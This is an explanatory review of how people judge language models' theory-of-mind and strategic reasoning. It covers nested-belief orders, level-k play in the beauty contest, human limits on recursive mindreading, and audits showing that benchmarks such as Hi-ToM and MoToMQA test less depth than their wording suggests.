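# Human evaluation of multi-step strategic and theory-of-mind reasoning in language models

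## What does a judge of deep reasoning have to assess?

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend, and to use that to predict their behaviour. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in a 1978 paper on chimpanzees, and other psychologists soon built tests of it for children. Researchers now give similar tests to language models. They also have the models play games in which the best move depends on what the other players expect.

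The interest is partly practical. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes dialogue agents that developers have built to estimate what a partner knows or intends before replying. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) adds a safety reason: a player who reasons deeply about others can exploit one who reasons less deeply, and people reason only to a limited depth.

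People judge much of language models' multi-step strategic and theory-of-mind reasoning, either as graders in research or as users who have to decide whether to trust an explanation. A judge here is a person who evaluates a model's answer, move or reasoning.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Amy, Ben and Carol put a cake in the fridge. Carol goes home. Amy moves the cake to the oven while Ben watches, and then Ben goes home. Now alone, Amy moves the cake to the cupboard.

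| Order | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| First | Where does Amy think the cake is? | Cupboard |
| Second | Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is? | Oven |
| Third | Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is? | Fridge |

Amy put the cake in the cupboard herself, so the first-order question is easy. Ben last saw the cake go into the oven, and Amy knows that he saw this and left before the final move. The third-order question also depends on where Ben thinks Carol believes the cake is. He knows that she left while the cake was in the fridge, so he expects her to look there, and Amy can work that out.

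The order of a question is the number of nested mental states in it. "Where is the cake?" has order zero. The cake story is related to the Sally-Anne test from child psychology. In that test, Anne moves an object while Sally is out of the room, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (2018) adapted the test for machines, using a story about milk moved from a fridge to a pantry and a second-order question about where Anne thinks Sally will search.

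Published figures for order may not be comparable, because authors count it differently. In MoToMQA, a set of hand-written stories with true-or-false statements, the person answering and every mental-state verb each add one level. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recounted the statements by nesting alone and found that those at level six nest only three or four mental states.

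### Reasoning in levels

Beliefs nest slightly differently in games. In the level-k model of strategic play, a level-0 player does not reason strategically, a level-1 player assumes that everyone else is level-0 and picks the best response, a level-2 player picks the best response to level-1 players, and so on. If aₖ is the choice of a level-k player and BR means "best response to", then aₖ = BR(aₖ₋₁).

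The usual illustration is the 2/3 beauty contest. All players choose a number from 0 to 100 at the same time, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. The name goes back to John Maynard Keynes, who compared investors to the readers of a newspaper competition trying to pick the faces that other readers would pick. Suppose level-0 players average 50, either because they choose at random or because the midpoint stands out. A level-1 player then chooses two thirds of 50, which is 33.3. Level 2 takes two thirds of that and chooses 22.2, level 3 chooses 14.8, and in general level k chooses 50 × (2/3)ᵏ. (This ignores the player's own effect on the average. In a group of sixteen, the number that exactly hits the level-1 target is 32.6.)

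The sequence shrinks towards 0, and everyone choosing 0 is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only set of choices from which no single player gains by switching. If the highest number chosen is above 0, two thirds of the average is below it, so the player who chose it would have a better chance with a lower number. The same argument applies to each new highest number until everyone chooses 0.

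Real players do not go that far. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran the 2/3 version with 67 people in four groups. Their first-round choices averaged 36.73, so the target was about 24.5, close to the level-2 choice. About a quarter of the players chose a number near that. Nobody chose 0, which would have lost.

Nagel used the phrase "depth of reasoning" for the number of these steps that a player takes. The phrase also works for nested beliefs, so depth here means the number of nested or iterated steps a reasoner actually carried out, and order means the number the question mentions. A judge can read the order from the question's wording but usually has to infer the depth.

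### Right, valid and deep

A judge can assess whether the answer is right, whether each step is valid, and how deep the reasoning goes. When the reasoning involves nested beliefs, judging the steps and depth by the answer alone quickly leads to mistakes.

On the third-order question about the cake, one reasoner ignores Amy and Ben, asks only where Carol last saw the cake, and correctly answers "fridge" after reasoning through one layer. Another goes through Amy, Ben and Carol in turn but misreads the story, thinking Carol is still in the kitchen when the cake goes into the oven, and wrongly answers "oven" after reasoning through all three layers. A judge who saw only the two answers would get the depths the wrong way round. The first reasoner gave a partial-chain answer, one that follows only some of the nested mental states and may still be correct. Some questions make this shortcut easy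 because a single event settles every layer, as when all the characters watch the cake's last move together. You et al. count the distinct events needed to settle the layers and call the result a question's effective order.

In Nagel's beauty contest groups, too, a player who wrote down 25 because her birthday fell on the 25th would have come very close to the target without reasoning about the others. A player who followed the equilibrium argument all the way to 0 would have reasoned validly from the premise that everyone else does the same, but that premise was false.

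*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists three ways a model can reach a correct answer without sound reasoning: memorisation, a spurious cue, and errors that happen to cancel. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) gives a rough figure for mathematics. Of the 996 correct answers it collected, 66 (6.6%) came with reasoning that scored 3 or lower on its measure of process quality. Most of the correct answers had decent reasoning behind them, so a judge who relied on the answer would seldom have been misled. The answer is probably a less reliable guide when the task involves nested beliefs. A story about a cake offers only a handful of locations, so a model is much more likely to pick the right one by accident than to hit the solution of a mathematics problem.

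A model can also choose the right reason but the wrong answer. Chung and colleagues had eight models choose from menus that paired every candidate answer to a theory-of-mind question with every candidate reason. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, picked the right reason with a wrong answer 23.8% of the time and the right answer with a wrong reason 13.0% of the time. All eight models made the first kind of error more often than the second. The models only had to recognise a supplied reason, so the result is weak evidence about reasons they write themselves.

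Reasoning can also be valid at every step but have the wrong number of steps. The clearest example is from Zhang and Sarkar. In one of their games, players request a number from 50 to 70, and each further level of reasoning lowers the correct request by two, from 70 to 68 to 66 and so on. The experimenters told each model how sophisticated its opponent was, then examined both its move and its reasoning text, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the correct request in 49% of trials and came within one level of it in 99%. Its individual best responses were correct, but its chain of reasoning was the wrong length, typically one step short once the target went beyond level 4, so a judge who checked each line of the text would have found no error.

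Judges may struggle to assess reasoning separately from the final answer. *EngTrace* (2025), an engineering benchmark (a standard set of test problems), reports that whether the final answer was right almost perfectly predicted whether experts judged the response sound (0.974, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction). Sound reasoning and right answers may really go together on engineering problems, or the experts may have based their verdicts on the answer; the statistic can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the overall verdict added almost no information beyond the answer, and the benchmark's designers relied instead on labels for individual steps and milestones. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), human raters also agreed with one another less about an agent's steps than about its result.

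### Choosing a depth and reasoning at it

In *Mind Your Theory*, Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2025) divide theory-of-mind tasks into two steps. The reasoner first decides whether the situation calls for thinking about other minds and, if it does, how deeply to mentalise (how many layers of belief to model). It then infers who believes what at that depth.

The question in the cake story specifies how many layers to follow. In the beauty contest, players must decide how deep to go, and that decision is nearly the whole problem. The arithmetic is simple, so the main difficulty is guessing how many times the other players will have multiplied by two thirds. The greatest depth is therefore not always the right one. Wagner and colleagues point out that a shallow reasoner may miss another's malicious intent, while one who mentalises deeply in a cooperative setting may see harm where none exists.

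A wrong answer does not show which step failed. Someone who answers "oven" to the third-order cake question may have stopped at Ben (a failure of depth) or gone on to Carol and reasoned about her incorrectly (a failure of inference). A right answer is also weak evidence of mentalising when the task can be solved without it.

Wagner and colleagues claim that most benchmarks test only the inference, and they support this with a small experiment. They took 100 questions each from Hi-ToM, a set of stories with questions up to fourth order, and FANToM, a set of conversations that characters join and leave. Models had to state the order of each question instead of answering it. GPT-4o (2024) was right for 92% of the Hi-ToM questions and 86% of the FANToM questions, and for 100% and 92% when it could write out its reasoning first. The scores were the same whether or not the model saw the story,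 so the wording of the question was enough to identify its order. Since models of that generation still got many of the belief questions wrong, Wagner and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lay in the inference.

That seems right about the benchmarks but is less clear about the models. A model that can count the thinkers named in a question, when asked and given instructions, may not notice in the middle of a negotiation that the other side expects a bluff. The paper also acknowledges that a model might state the correct depth and still lose track and stop early when it has to reason. Sonnet's results in Zhang and Sarkar's games look a lot like that, since the prompt described the opponent's level and the model's chain of reasoning was still one step short.

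### What to check a judge against

To test how well judges perform, researchers need cases where the truth is known independently of anyone's opinion. There are roughly four ways to get such cases, and they do not all help answer the same question.

You et al. decide who sees what, and who knows that they saw it, before writing any prose, and the correct answers follow from that plan. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) also generates its stories from a storyboard. Errors can still enter between the plan and the published answer. Hi-ToM contains each of its 600 questions twice, in two prompt formats, and You et al. found that the two copies have different "correct" answers for 138 of them, including 55 of the 120 fourth-order questions. A judge who disagrees with the answer key on one of these 138 questions may well be right.

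**Solved games.** If the rules and the opponent's level of reasoning are fixed, the best move and every step towards it can be calculated. A researcher can then check the answer and, if the reasoner has written down the steps, count them and check that each is valid.

In hidden-role party games such as Werewolf, the organiser assigns secret identities at the start, so anyone can check a player's or judge's suspicions against them after the game. The identities show who was lying, but not how many levels of reasoning about other players' beliefs led to a correct suspicion.

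**Interventions on the model.** In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) deleted one sentence from a model's reasoning text and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If its meaning changed, the later sentence had depended on the deleted one. Of the four methods, only this one tests what the model's output relied on. This matters for judging depth because a model could write out three layers of belief and use only one.

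People in these studies were either test-takers or judges. Nagel's players and the participants to whom You and colleagues gave nested-belief stories were test-takers, who did the reasoning themselves. Levy and colleagues' participants were judges, who read a model's reasoning and tried to say which sentence mattered. Someone who does poorly as a test-taker is not necessarily a poor judge. The test-takers in the study by You and colleagues could not reread the stories while they answered, whereas a judge normally can, and checking a finished chain of beliefs may be easier than building one. But a judge can be misled by a fluent explanation, which a test-taker does not have.

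Researchers often measure judges' accuracy, which is how often a verdict matches a known truth, and their agreement, which is how often they give the same verdict, whether or not it is true. The two can differ widely. In Levy and colleagues' data, on questions where at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, that sentence was right only about 40% of the time.

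## How many levels of nested belief can people follow?

Adults are usually said to follow about five levels of nested belief. The figure goes back to 1998, when the psychologists Peter Kinderman, Robin Dunbar and Richard Bentall gave 77 undergraduates a set of stories about everyday mix-ups and intrigues, followed by questions about who thought what about whom. In this test, known as the Imposing Memory Task, an experimenter usually reads each story aloud, and participants then either judge statements true or false or choose between two statements.

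*Theory of Mind Development in Adolescence and Early Adulthood* (Valle, Massaro and colleagues, 2015) used the task with Italian students. The task's easiest questions concern a single character's wish, such as whether Sam wanted to go to the post office for a stamp or a tax disc. The hardest involve a chain of five mental states, beginning with what John thought Pamela thought he wanted. Other questions test only memory for the facts of the story.

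In early studies, adults did well up to a certain number of levels and then much worse. Stiller and Dunbar (2007), in *Perspective-taking and memory capacity predict social network size*, related skill at following nested beliefs to the number of close friends a person has. Oesch and Dunbar (2017) revised the stories in response to criticism, wrote statements of up to nine levels, and found that the most common maximum among their 414 adults was five. Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023), in *Is Recursive “Mindreading” Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?*, summarize the resulting view that most adults can follow four or five levels of nested belief and a sizeable minority can follow six to eight, although people seldom go beyond one or two levels in grammar or in games.

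These figures also depend on how levels are counted. O'Grady, Kliesch and colleagues (2015), in *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading, across implicit and explicit tasks*, point out that most studies of adults count the participant's own thought as the first level, while child psychologists start with the first character's. By the child psychologists' count, which matches the order of a question, the drop in the early studies came after four levels. Oesch and Dunbar's nine-level statement contains nine mental states belonging to characters, so its labelled level is the same as its order.

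### Faults in the early questions

O'Grady and colleagues obtained the stories from Dunbar and examined all 50 questions about mental states. In 13 questions, the mental states were not all nested inside one another. One supposedly fourth-level statement was that Simon imagined that Betty wanted to marry Edward, but that Edward wanted to marry Susan, whom Jim would have liked to marry. It mentions four people's mental states, but a participant can split it into three separate claims about what Simon imagined, none more than two levels deep. Another seven questions had no answer in the story. For example, participants had to say whether Henry wanted to play a trick when they knew only that one colleague suspected it and another did not.

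A broken chain makes a high level look easier than it is, while an unanswerable question lowers scores. O'Grady and colleagues suspected that the tests had underestimated people, so they wrote four new stories to check.

The participants were 66 students at the University of Edinburgh. Each story had a plot with seven levels of nested mental states and, for comparison, seven levels of some other nested relation such as possession. Each story had two filmed versions. Actors performed it in what the experimenters called the implicit version, and a narrator told it to the camera in the explicit version. The questions also came in implicit and explicit forms. For each question, participants watched two short clips and picked the one that fitted the story, so guessing would have been right half the time. They could watch the story as often as they liked before the questions began, but not after.

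The participants answered about 90% of all questions correctly, including the comparison questions, and did no worse at level seven than at level one. However, they became less confident in their answers to the mental-state questions as the levels rose. O'Grady and colleagues concluded that the participants had underrated themselves, and that following nested beliefs may be like seeing, which is easy to do even though it is complicated to describe.

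### Answers that need only part of the chain

Wilson and colleagues doubted this, partly because the number of possibilities grows so quickly. Suppose two people are playing hide-and-seek with two hiding places, and a spectator tracks their beliefs. At level 1 there are four possibilities, since either player may think of either place. At level 2 each of those splits in two. For example, if the first player is thinking of the first place, they may believe the second player is thinking of the same place or the other one. Every further level doubles the number again.

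| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible belief states | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |

With p people, h hiding places and k levels, there are ph × (ph − h)ᵏ⁻¹ possible combinations. Each new level can belong to anyone except the person just named, and can contain any of the h possible beliefs. Three people with two possible beliefs give 6 × 4⁸, or 393,216, combinations at level 9.

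Each question names the people in order, so a reader can answer it by starting with the innermost belief and working outwards, one step per layer, without having to search the whole set. Wilson and colleagues accept that earlier researchers may never have meant that participants had the whole set in mind. But if participants did not, it is unclear what they were doing when they got a nine-level question right.

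Participants may have followed only part of the chain. In one of Oesch and Dunbar's stories, Betty and Brian send their housemate Frank shopping, and he leaves the list at home. The nine-level statement begins "Frank realised that Betty wanted Brian to think that Frank believed" and continues through five more mental states to Betty's wish for free-range or organic food. The statement is false. Wilson and colleagues wrote out every shortened version that a participant might use instead, eight that keep only the beginning of the chain and eight that keep only the end. Fourteen of the 16 are also false, so they lead to the correct answer. Only the two shortest are true, because Frank did realise that he should buy the food and Betty did want him to.

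A participant who considers only whether Frank was confused about what Betty wanted will decide that he wasn't, answer "false", and score a point at level nine. One who guesses will get the point half the time. Wilson and colleagues found similar problems in more than half of the questions in both Oesch and Dunbar's study and O'Grady's. Many of the other questions had ambiguous pronouns or came with stories that left it unclear what the characters knew about one another.

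O'Grady and colleagues tried to prevent shortcuts. In one of their fourth-level pairs, the two options differ only in whether Stephen knows that Elaine knows how Bernard feels about dating her. They argued that participants had to understand everything after the first verb to choose correctly, but that seems too strong. A participant who remembers only that Stephen knew the gossip will lean towards "knows", regardless of what Elaine knows. The flat scores are hard to interpret for the same reason. Scores would stay flat if deep nesting were effortless, but also if people answered the level-seven questions with much the same shallow check as the level-two ones.

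### Stories in which shortcuts fail

To tell these apart, Wilson and colleagues wrote stories in which stopping early usually leads to a wrong answer. In one, Peter leaves his drawing in a box in the garden and goes indoors. His sister Mary hides it behind a bush while Mum, Dad and Gran watch. The wind then blows it under the car. The adults see this, but Mary does not. Mum goes to answer the door. Dad tells Mary to take the drawing to the kitchen, and on the way Gran suggests the study instead. Mary leaves it in the living room with Peter, who later moves it to his bedroom. The question is where Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks the drawing is.

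| Whose thoughts the reader follows | Answer reached |
|---|---|
| Gran | Study |
| Dad, Gran | Kitchen |
| Mum, Dad, Gran | Under the car |
| Mary, Mum, Dad, Gran | Behind the bush |
| Peter, Mary, Mum, Dad, Gran | Little box (correct) |
| Peter | Bedroom |
| Peter, Mary | Living room |

With seven options, chance was 14.3%. A reader can still arrive at the box without following the whole chain, by starting with Peter and stopping after three or four people. The answer is also slightly open to doubt. Peter meets Mary indoors with the picture, so he might well suspect that the adults saw her take it out of the box, but no other option fits better.

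Wilson and colleagues recruited 76 people in the United Kingdom through an online platform for their first study. They analysed answers from 66, after excluding people who failed simple checks or took far too little or far too much time. Everyone read two of Oesch and Dunbar's stories and then the two new ones, and answered one level-5 question on each. The questions on the old stories now had seven options too, which removed the advantage of a true-or-false format. Participants could see the text while they answered and had no time limit. Half were promised an extra $4 if they answered every question correctly.

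| Level-5 questions | No bonus | Bonus | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original stories | 74% | 84% | 80% |
| Revised stories | 23% | 11% | 17% |

The bonus made no statistically significant difference on either kind of story. On the revised stories, participants as a group were barely distinguishable from people choosing at random. A story needed nine correct answers out of 33 to beat chance, and only one story, in the group without a bonus, reached nine. If everyone who lost track of the chain had guessed evenly among the options, 17% correct would mean that about 3% followed it to the end. The true share could be higher, because people who stop early tend to choose one of the prepared wrong answers and so do worse than guessers.

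The 80% score shows that people understood the story they read, but it can't show that they followed five levels of nested belief. One of the two original stories is about a boastful job applicant called Gavin, and the correct answer is that it would help if he were less condescending. All the other applicants think so, which means a reader can start at either end of the chain of beliefs, stop anywhere, and still reach that answer.

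Other differences between the stories may have widened the gap. The revised ones came last, when participants may have been tired, and had five characters instead of four. One was about 170 words longer than the rest. The order can't explain much of the gap, because a second group who saw only the revised stories got 15% right. The extra characters and locations are a more plausible cause. Adults found even two-level questions about these stories harder than one would expect, given that many five- and six-year-olds pass the standard two-level test. Wilson and colleagues reply that a valid level-5 question needs that many people and places. That is probably true, but it means the 17% reflects the difficulty of keeping track of a busy plot as well as the difficulty of nesting.

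### Working memory

Both kinds of difficulty put a load on working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while doing something with it. Valle and colleagues tested 110 people in three groups with average ages of 14.8, 17.8 and 22.8. On the Imposing Memory Task, where guessing would have given 50%, they got 99% right at level one and 97% at level two, then 84%, 87% and 86% at levels three to five. The level-five figure appears to rest on a single question, because the spread of scores matches what all-or-nothing marking would produce. Total scores rose only weakly with working memory, with a correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation between people.

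The same participants also took a test based on a story about three brothers and an object that changes place. They had to predict what a character would do from a third-order belief and then explain the prediction. On average they earned 0.40 of a possible 1.5 points, about 27%, against 84% on the third-level questions of the Imposing Memory Task. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because explanations counted for two thirds of the points on the new test. Still, the gap is wide, given that the same people took both tests at nominally the same level. Like Wilson's results, it suggests that people could answer the Imposing Memory Task questions correctly without much depth of reasoning about beliefs. The oldest group did best on the new test, even after Valle and colleagues allowed for working memory and language.

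A study of younger children gives a better idea of working memory's possible role. Arslan, Hohenberger and Verbrugge (2017), in *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind*, tested 89 Turkish children, 41 aged four and a half to six and a half and 48 aged six and a half to almost nine. The children answered second-order questions, such as where Ayla thinks Murat will look for the chocolate. They also took two memory tests. In the simpler one, they repeated lists of words. In the harder one, they heard sentences such as "Bananas ride bicycles", judged whether each was true, and then recalled the last word of each sentence in reverse order.

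The harder test was the main predictor of success on the belief questions. In the younger group, its correlation with correct answers was 0.51, and it still predicted them after the researchers controlled for age and the simple word test, which did not predict correct answers. Among the older children, it predicted only how well they explained their answers, probably because most of them answered correctly.

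Arslan and colleagues think that people deal with nested beliefs one piece at a time. For example, a child works out what Murat knows, stores it, works out what Ayla knows about that, and then retrieves the first result to combine the two. Holding several facts in mind isn't enough if the child loses one while processing the next. Their evidence is thin in one respect, since only nine of the 41 younger children scored above zero on the harder memory test. It also comes from children reasoning at two levels, so applying it to adults at five levels is a guess. They do cite an experiment by McKinnon and Moscovitch in which a demanding second task hurt young adults' second-order reasoning more than their first-order reasoning. Without the second task, second-order performance did not suffer.

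### The case for a higher limit

The disputed scores are not the only support for a high capacity. O'Grady and colleagues argue that experimenters usually test mindreading unnaturally, by describing a social situation in words, when people normally watch one unfold. Children pass simple false-belief tests much earlier when experimenters measure their reactions than when they ask questions. In O'Grady's study, participants replayed the question clips more often as the levels rose, except when actors performed questions about mental states. Wilson and colleagues used only written stories, so they have not shown that people would do as badly with a scene they could watch. But participants can still use the shortcuts when a scene is acted out, and none of these studies combined filmed scenes with questions designed to catch answers based on only part of the chain.

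Scores on the older tasks also correlate with measures outside the laboratory. Stiller and Dunbar found that mentalising skill was the better explanation of the size of a person's innermost circle of friends. Other researchers have linked higher scores to cooperation and to the volume of certain brain areas. Hirashima and Igarashi, in *Is Mentalizing Essential to Predict Human Network Size?*, object that no rigorous evidence shows that mentalising directly supports a person's active network of about 150 people, and that reading so many minds would be inefficient. Their objection does not address the result about close friends. But a test can identify socially skilled people without measuring how many levels they follow. Wilson and colleagues suggest that sociable people may put more effort into following a complicated story about other people.

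A third argument comes from language. According to an influential account by the philosopher Paul Grice, a speaker intends the listener to recognise the speaker's intention to tell them something, so even a simple remark involves several nested mental states. If ordinary conversation works like this, everyone must routinely handle deep nesting. Some researchers deny that conversation needs it. Others think a specialised mental mechanism handles it, in which case skill at conversation might not carry over to puzzles about Gran and the drawing.

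Wilson and colleagues also suggest that the old stories may be more realistic. In ordinary life people often share the same information, so someone who follows only two levels of a long chain of beliefs usually still reaches the right answer. That would explain how people get by socially with a limit well below five levels. This shortcut is little help to someone grading questions in which every character has seen something different.

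### What the limit means for a judge

Most participants in this research, including O'Grady's, answered from memory. Forgetting the plot doesn't seem to be the only difficulty a judge would face, since Wilson's participants could reread, had no time limit, and still got 17%. They were less thorough than a careful judge might be. They spent about 14 minutes on all four stories, and no one in that study suggested taking notes. Wilson and colleagues expect people to reach higher levels with pen and paper or a spreadsheet. In their second study, a larger bonus, encouragement and guided steps raised the figure to 45%.

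People often grade an answer by working out their own and comparing the two. On the revised stories, a judge who did no better than Wilson's participants would reach the correct answer about one time in six, and so would reject most of a model's correct answers. The judge would also accept some wrong ones, because people and models can take the same shortcut. If both work out only where Gran thinks the drawing is, both will say "the study", and the judge will mark the model's wrong answer as correct.

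If Arslan and colleagues are right about where the difficulty lies, a model's reasoning text should help the judge, because it puts the beliefs in order and writes down each intermediate result. The judge can check one link at a time, for instance whether Mum was still in the garden when the wind blew. Missing links are harder to catch, because the judge has to compare the text with the question and count the people.

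Judges' own sense of difficulty may be somewhat useful. O'Grady and colleagues thought their participants were mistaken to become less confident, because accuracy had stayed high. But if participants reached many of the correct answers by following only part of the chain of beliefs, they had some reason to be less sure.

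## Does a deeply nested question require deep reasoning?

Partial-chain answers raised people's scores on the older tests of nested belief, and they can do the same for language models. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) reported that GPT-4 matched adults overall on a test of this kind and exceeded them at the sixth order. Street and colleagues (2026) repeated the claim in Frontiers in Human Neuroscience. GPT-4 was tested in January 2024 and is now several generations old, so the result is out of date, but the test questions still show how hard it is to infer depth of reasoning from a score.

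The test, MoToMQA, has seven stories of about 200 words on subjects such as workplace competition, infidelity and a death. Each story comes with ten statements about mental states and ten about plain facts. The mental-state statements include one true and one false statement at each level from two to six. The published level is at least one higher than the order of the statement.

Street and colleagues collected 29,259 responses from adults in the United Kingdom whose first language was English. Each person read one story and judged one statement. Some could still see the story while they answered and others could not, but their scores did not differ significantly (92.1% against 88.6% on the mental-state statements). For each model, the researchers took whichever of "true" and "false" had the higher probability as its answer, and the model wrote no explanation.

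| Published level | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 3 | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| 4 | 73% | 79% | 82% |
| 5 | 82% | 77% | 98% |
| 6 | 93% | 71% | 82% |
| All | 89% | 84% | 90% |

GPT-4's lead at level six is small. Each level had 56 verdicts, from 14 statements presented in four versions. GPT-4 got 52 right and people got 46, a difference that was not statistically significant in the researchers' own test. People's lead at level five was statistically significant. The statistics therefore don't fully support the claim that GPT-4 exceeded adults at level six.

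The human column is also easy to misread because it records majority verdicts. The human answer counted as correct if more than half of the roughly 52 people who saw a version of a statement judged it correctly. If each person had only a 60% chance of being right and answered independently, the majority would still be right about nine times in ten. GPT-4 was therefore compared with a majority vote, and a typical individual may have scored well below 90%.

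To explain the dip in scores at level four, Street and colleagues suggest that people may start using a new cognitive process at level five, and that GPT-4 may have learned the same pattern from human writing. A few awkward statements at level four would be a simpler explanation. The human score rises by nine verdicts out of 56 from level four to level five, and each statement supplies four verdicts, so three awkward statements would be enough. However, the researchers looked for something unusual in the level-four statements and found nothing.

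The journal version is more cautious than the preprint. The preprint's abstract said the best models had "a generalised capacity" for theory of mind. The journal abstract leaves this out, and the discussion warns that the scores may not carry over to dialogue or other natural settings.

### Counting the events behind a question

You et al. offer a way to check, before anyone answers a question, whether it has as many layers as its wording suggests. They split a question such as "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" into prefixes: what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on up to the full question. For each prefix, they find the latest event that settles it. An event settles a prefix if the first person knows of it, knows that the second person knows of it, and so on along the chain. The question's effective order is the number of different events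 they find.

For a question with k layers, sⱼ is the latest event that settles the first j layers. The effective order is the number of distinct events in this sequence, r = |{s₁, …, sₖ}|, which is never more than k. When r = k, the question has full effective order.

Here are two stories to go with the question. In the first, all four friends put the cake in the fridge, and then they all watch Amy move it to the cupboard. The second goes as follows:

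1. All four put the cake in the fridge, and Dan goes home.
2. Amy, Ben and Carol move it to the pantry, and Carol goes home.
3. Amy and Ben move it to the oven, and Ben goes home.
4. Amy, now alone, moves it to the cupboard.

| Prefix | First story | Second story |
|---|---|---|
| Amy | Cupboard (last move) | Cupboard (event 4) |
| Amy, Ben | Cupboard (last move) | Oven (event 3) |
| Amy, Ben, Carol | Cupboard (last move) | Pantry (event 2) |
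| Amy, Ben, Carol, Dan | Cupboard (last move) | Fridge (event 1) |
| Effective order | 1 | 4 |

Both questions have the same wording, and by the usual count both are fourth-order. In the first story, though, a reader can ignore all four people and just say where the cake is.

Layers collapse in three ways. In the simplest case, an added person saw the same event as the people before them, as in the first story. In the second, people left at different times but nobody moved the cake in between, so they hold the same belief. In the third, someone's claim or a sentence of the story gives a nested belief outright, which settles several layers at once.

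### How deep the published questions go

You and colleagues applied this measure to the highest-order questions in three existing benchmarks. Programs had generated the stories in all three, so there were logs of who did what and who was present.

| Benchmark | Questions | Order | Mean effective order | Full effective order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi (2019) | 1,998 | 2 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM (2025) | 3,298 | 2 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
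| Hi-ToM (2023) | 120 | 4 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

*HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) is the most relevant of these to claims about deep reasoning. In its generated stories, five characters enter a room, take turns to move an object or leave it where it is, and then go out. In half of the stories, some characters then make false claims about where the object is, either to everyone or to one other person. Of the 120 fourth-order questions, 26 depend on one event, 63 on two, 28 on three and only 3 on four. Fourth-order questions have two more layers of wording than second-order questions, but the mean effective order rises only from 1.40 to 2.07.

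A reader can be right by luck in a second way, because in 85% of the fourth-order questions the correct answer is the same as the answer to a shorter prefix or the object's real location. He et al. had already seen models benefit from this kind of overlap. GPT-4 did better when the answer to a higher-order question matched the answer to the first-order one. However, 59.8% of its fourth-order answers repeated its first-order answer, although only 22.2% of the correct ones did.

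Models still did badly on Hi-ToM in 2023. GPT-4 answered about 59% of the questions correctly, and its accuracy fell steeply as the order of the questions rose. He et al. took the fall as evidence against higher-order theory of mind in models. Part of the fall comes from their stricter score, which counts an answer only if the model also got every lower-order question on the same story right, so a deeper question can never score higher than a shallower one. But ordinary accuracy also fell, even though the questions seldom depend on more than two events. Long stories, lies and the wording of the questions may have caused many of the errors, so failure on a nominally deep question is as hard to interpret as success.

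MoToMQA does no better in the audit. Its stories are hand-written and have no logs, so You and colleagues had a language model mark the event behind each layer, which makes these figures less certain than the others. Mean effective order at published levels two to six was 1.00, 1.07, 1.50, 1.50 and 2.00. No statement above level three had full effective order, and none had an effective order above three. For 10 of the 21 true statements with three or more nested mental states, the story spells out the nested state, so a reader only has to find the sentence. GPT-4's 93% at "sixth order" came from statements that depend, on average, on two events. The human scores come from the same statements, so they are equally weak evidence about depth.

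### Grading against a faulty key

Judging answers to nested questions requires a reliable key, but Hi-ToM's key becomes less consistent as the order rises. The marked answers for the two copies of each question always agree at orders zero and one, but they differ for 35 of the 120 second-order questions, 48 of the third-order ones and 55 of the fourth-order ones.

At most one answer in each conflicting pair can be right, so at least 55 of the 240 marked answers at fourth order are wrong. Someone who reasoned perfectly and gave both copies the same answer could therefore score no more than 77%.

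Some disputes may come from the rules rather than from mistakes in the answer key. He and colleagues tell the model to assume that characters tend to lie, that a character trusts anyone who left the room after them, and that everyone knows the order in which people left. In one story, Aiden moves a pear to a blue crate and leaves. Isabella then moves it to a red treasure chest and leaves last. Aiden announces that the pear is in a blue drawer, and the model is asked where Aiden thinks Isabella thinks it is. Aiden knows that Isabella left after him, so he should expect her to doubt him. But He and colleagues also assume that speakers expect all their listeners to believe them, so their answer is the blue drawer. A careful judge could defend either answer, and a judge who hadn't seen the rules would probably have a third view about whom to trust.

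ToMi has a similar problem. You and colleagues worked out its answers from the logs. Their answers matched the published key on all 550 questions labelled as requiring theory of mind, but on only 68% of the 1,448 others. Arodi and Cheung had reported inconsistent labels in ToMi in 2021.

### Questions with every layer distinct

To test models on questions whose layers stay distinct, You and colleagues built HOPTOM from stories planned in advance. They certified a question only if it had full effective order. The plots involve secret observers, lies, honest mistakes and news that arrives late. There are 100 plots, each told once as a story and once as a dialogue. Each version has five certified questions, one at each order from one to five, and four controls. The wording of the controls is just as deeply nested, but their layers collapse or their answers match those of simpler questions.

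Four current models (GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) answered the certified questions without extended thinking, giving free-form rather than multiple-choice answers. Twenty people recruited through a Chinese online survey panel also answered questions on three of the stories.

| Order | Models, certified | People, certified | People, controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.5% | 58.3% | none |
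| 2 | 44.6% | 31.7% | 76.7% |
| 3 | 43.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

The model average hides large differences. GPT-6 Sol got 32.5% of the fourth-order questions right, about twice as many as any of the others.

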